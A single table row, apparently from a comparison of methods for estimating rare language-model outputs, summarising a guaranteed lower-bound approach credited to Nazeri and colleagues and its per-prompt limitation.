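| Guaranteed lower bound (Nazeri and colleagues) | Answers to a fixed prompt | Token probabilities and internal activations | Bounds far below 1 in a trillion, with no true rate for comparison | No, because it covers one prompt at a time |
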